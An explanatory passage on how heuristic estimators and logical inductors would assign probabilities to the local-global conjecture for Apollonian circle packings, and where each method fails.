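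The estimator would have been wrong about circle packings. Based on the number of circles and the allowed remainders, it would have assigned the local-global conjecture a probability of 1, even for the packing that starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8. As with the sum of two cubes, only the argument from quadratic reciprocity would have changed this to 0.

Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that work from definitions and do not generalise from examples. If such an estimator were given a list of missing curvatures, such as 36, 144 and 324, it would change its estimates for those numbers only. The conjecture allows finitely many exceptions, so its estimated probability would stay at 1.

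A logical inductor can generalise from examples. The square of 6 × 2ⁿ is missing from this packing for every n, and a computer can prove each case by listing all the circles up to that curvature, although the number of circles grows exponentially with n. By the theorem about patterns, the inductor would give the nth case a credence near 1 by day n once n is large enough, without using reciprocity. But it could still give the conjecture a high credence for a long time, because no finite number of missing squares contradicts it.

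Before 2023, it would have been useful to know the probability that circle packings had some unnoticed structure, but neither method reliably estimates this. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator could accept arguments about the probability of undiscovered structure, which would keep it from giving the conjecture a probability of exactly 1. But it might then keep a true conjecture's probability below 1 forever, to allow for a counterargument that does not exist.
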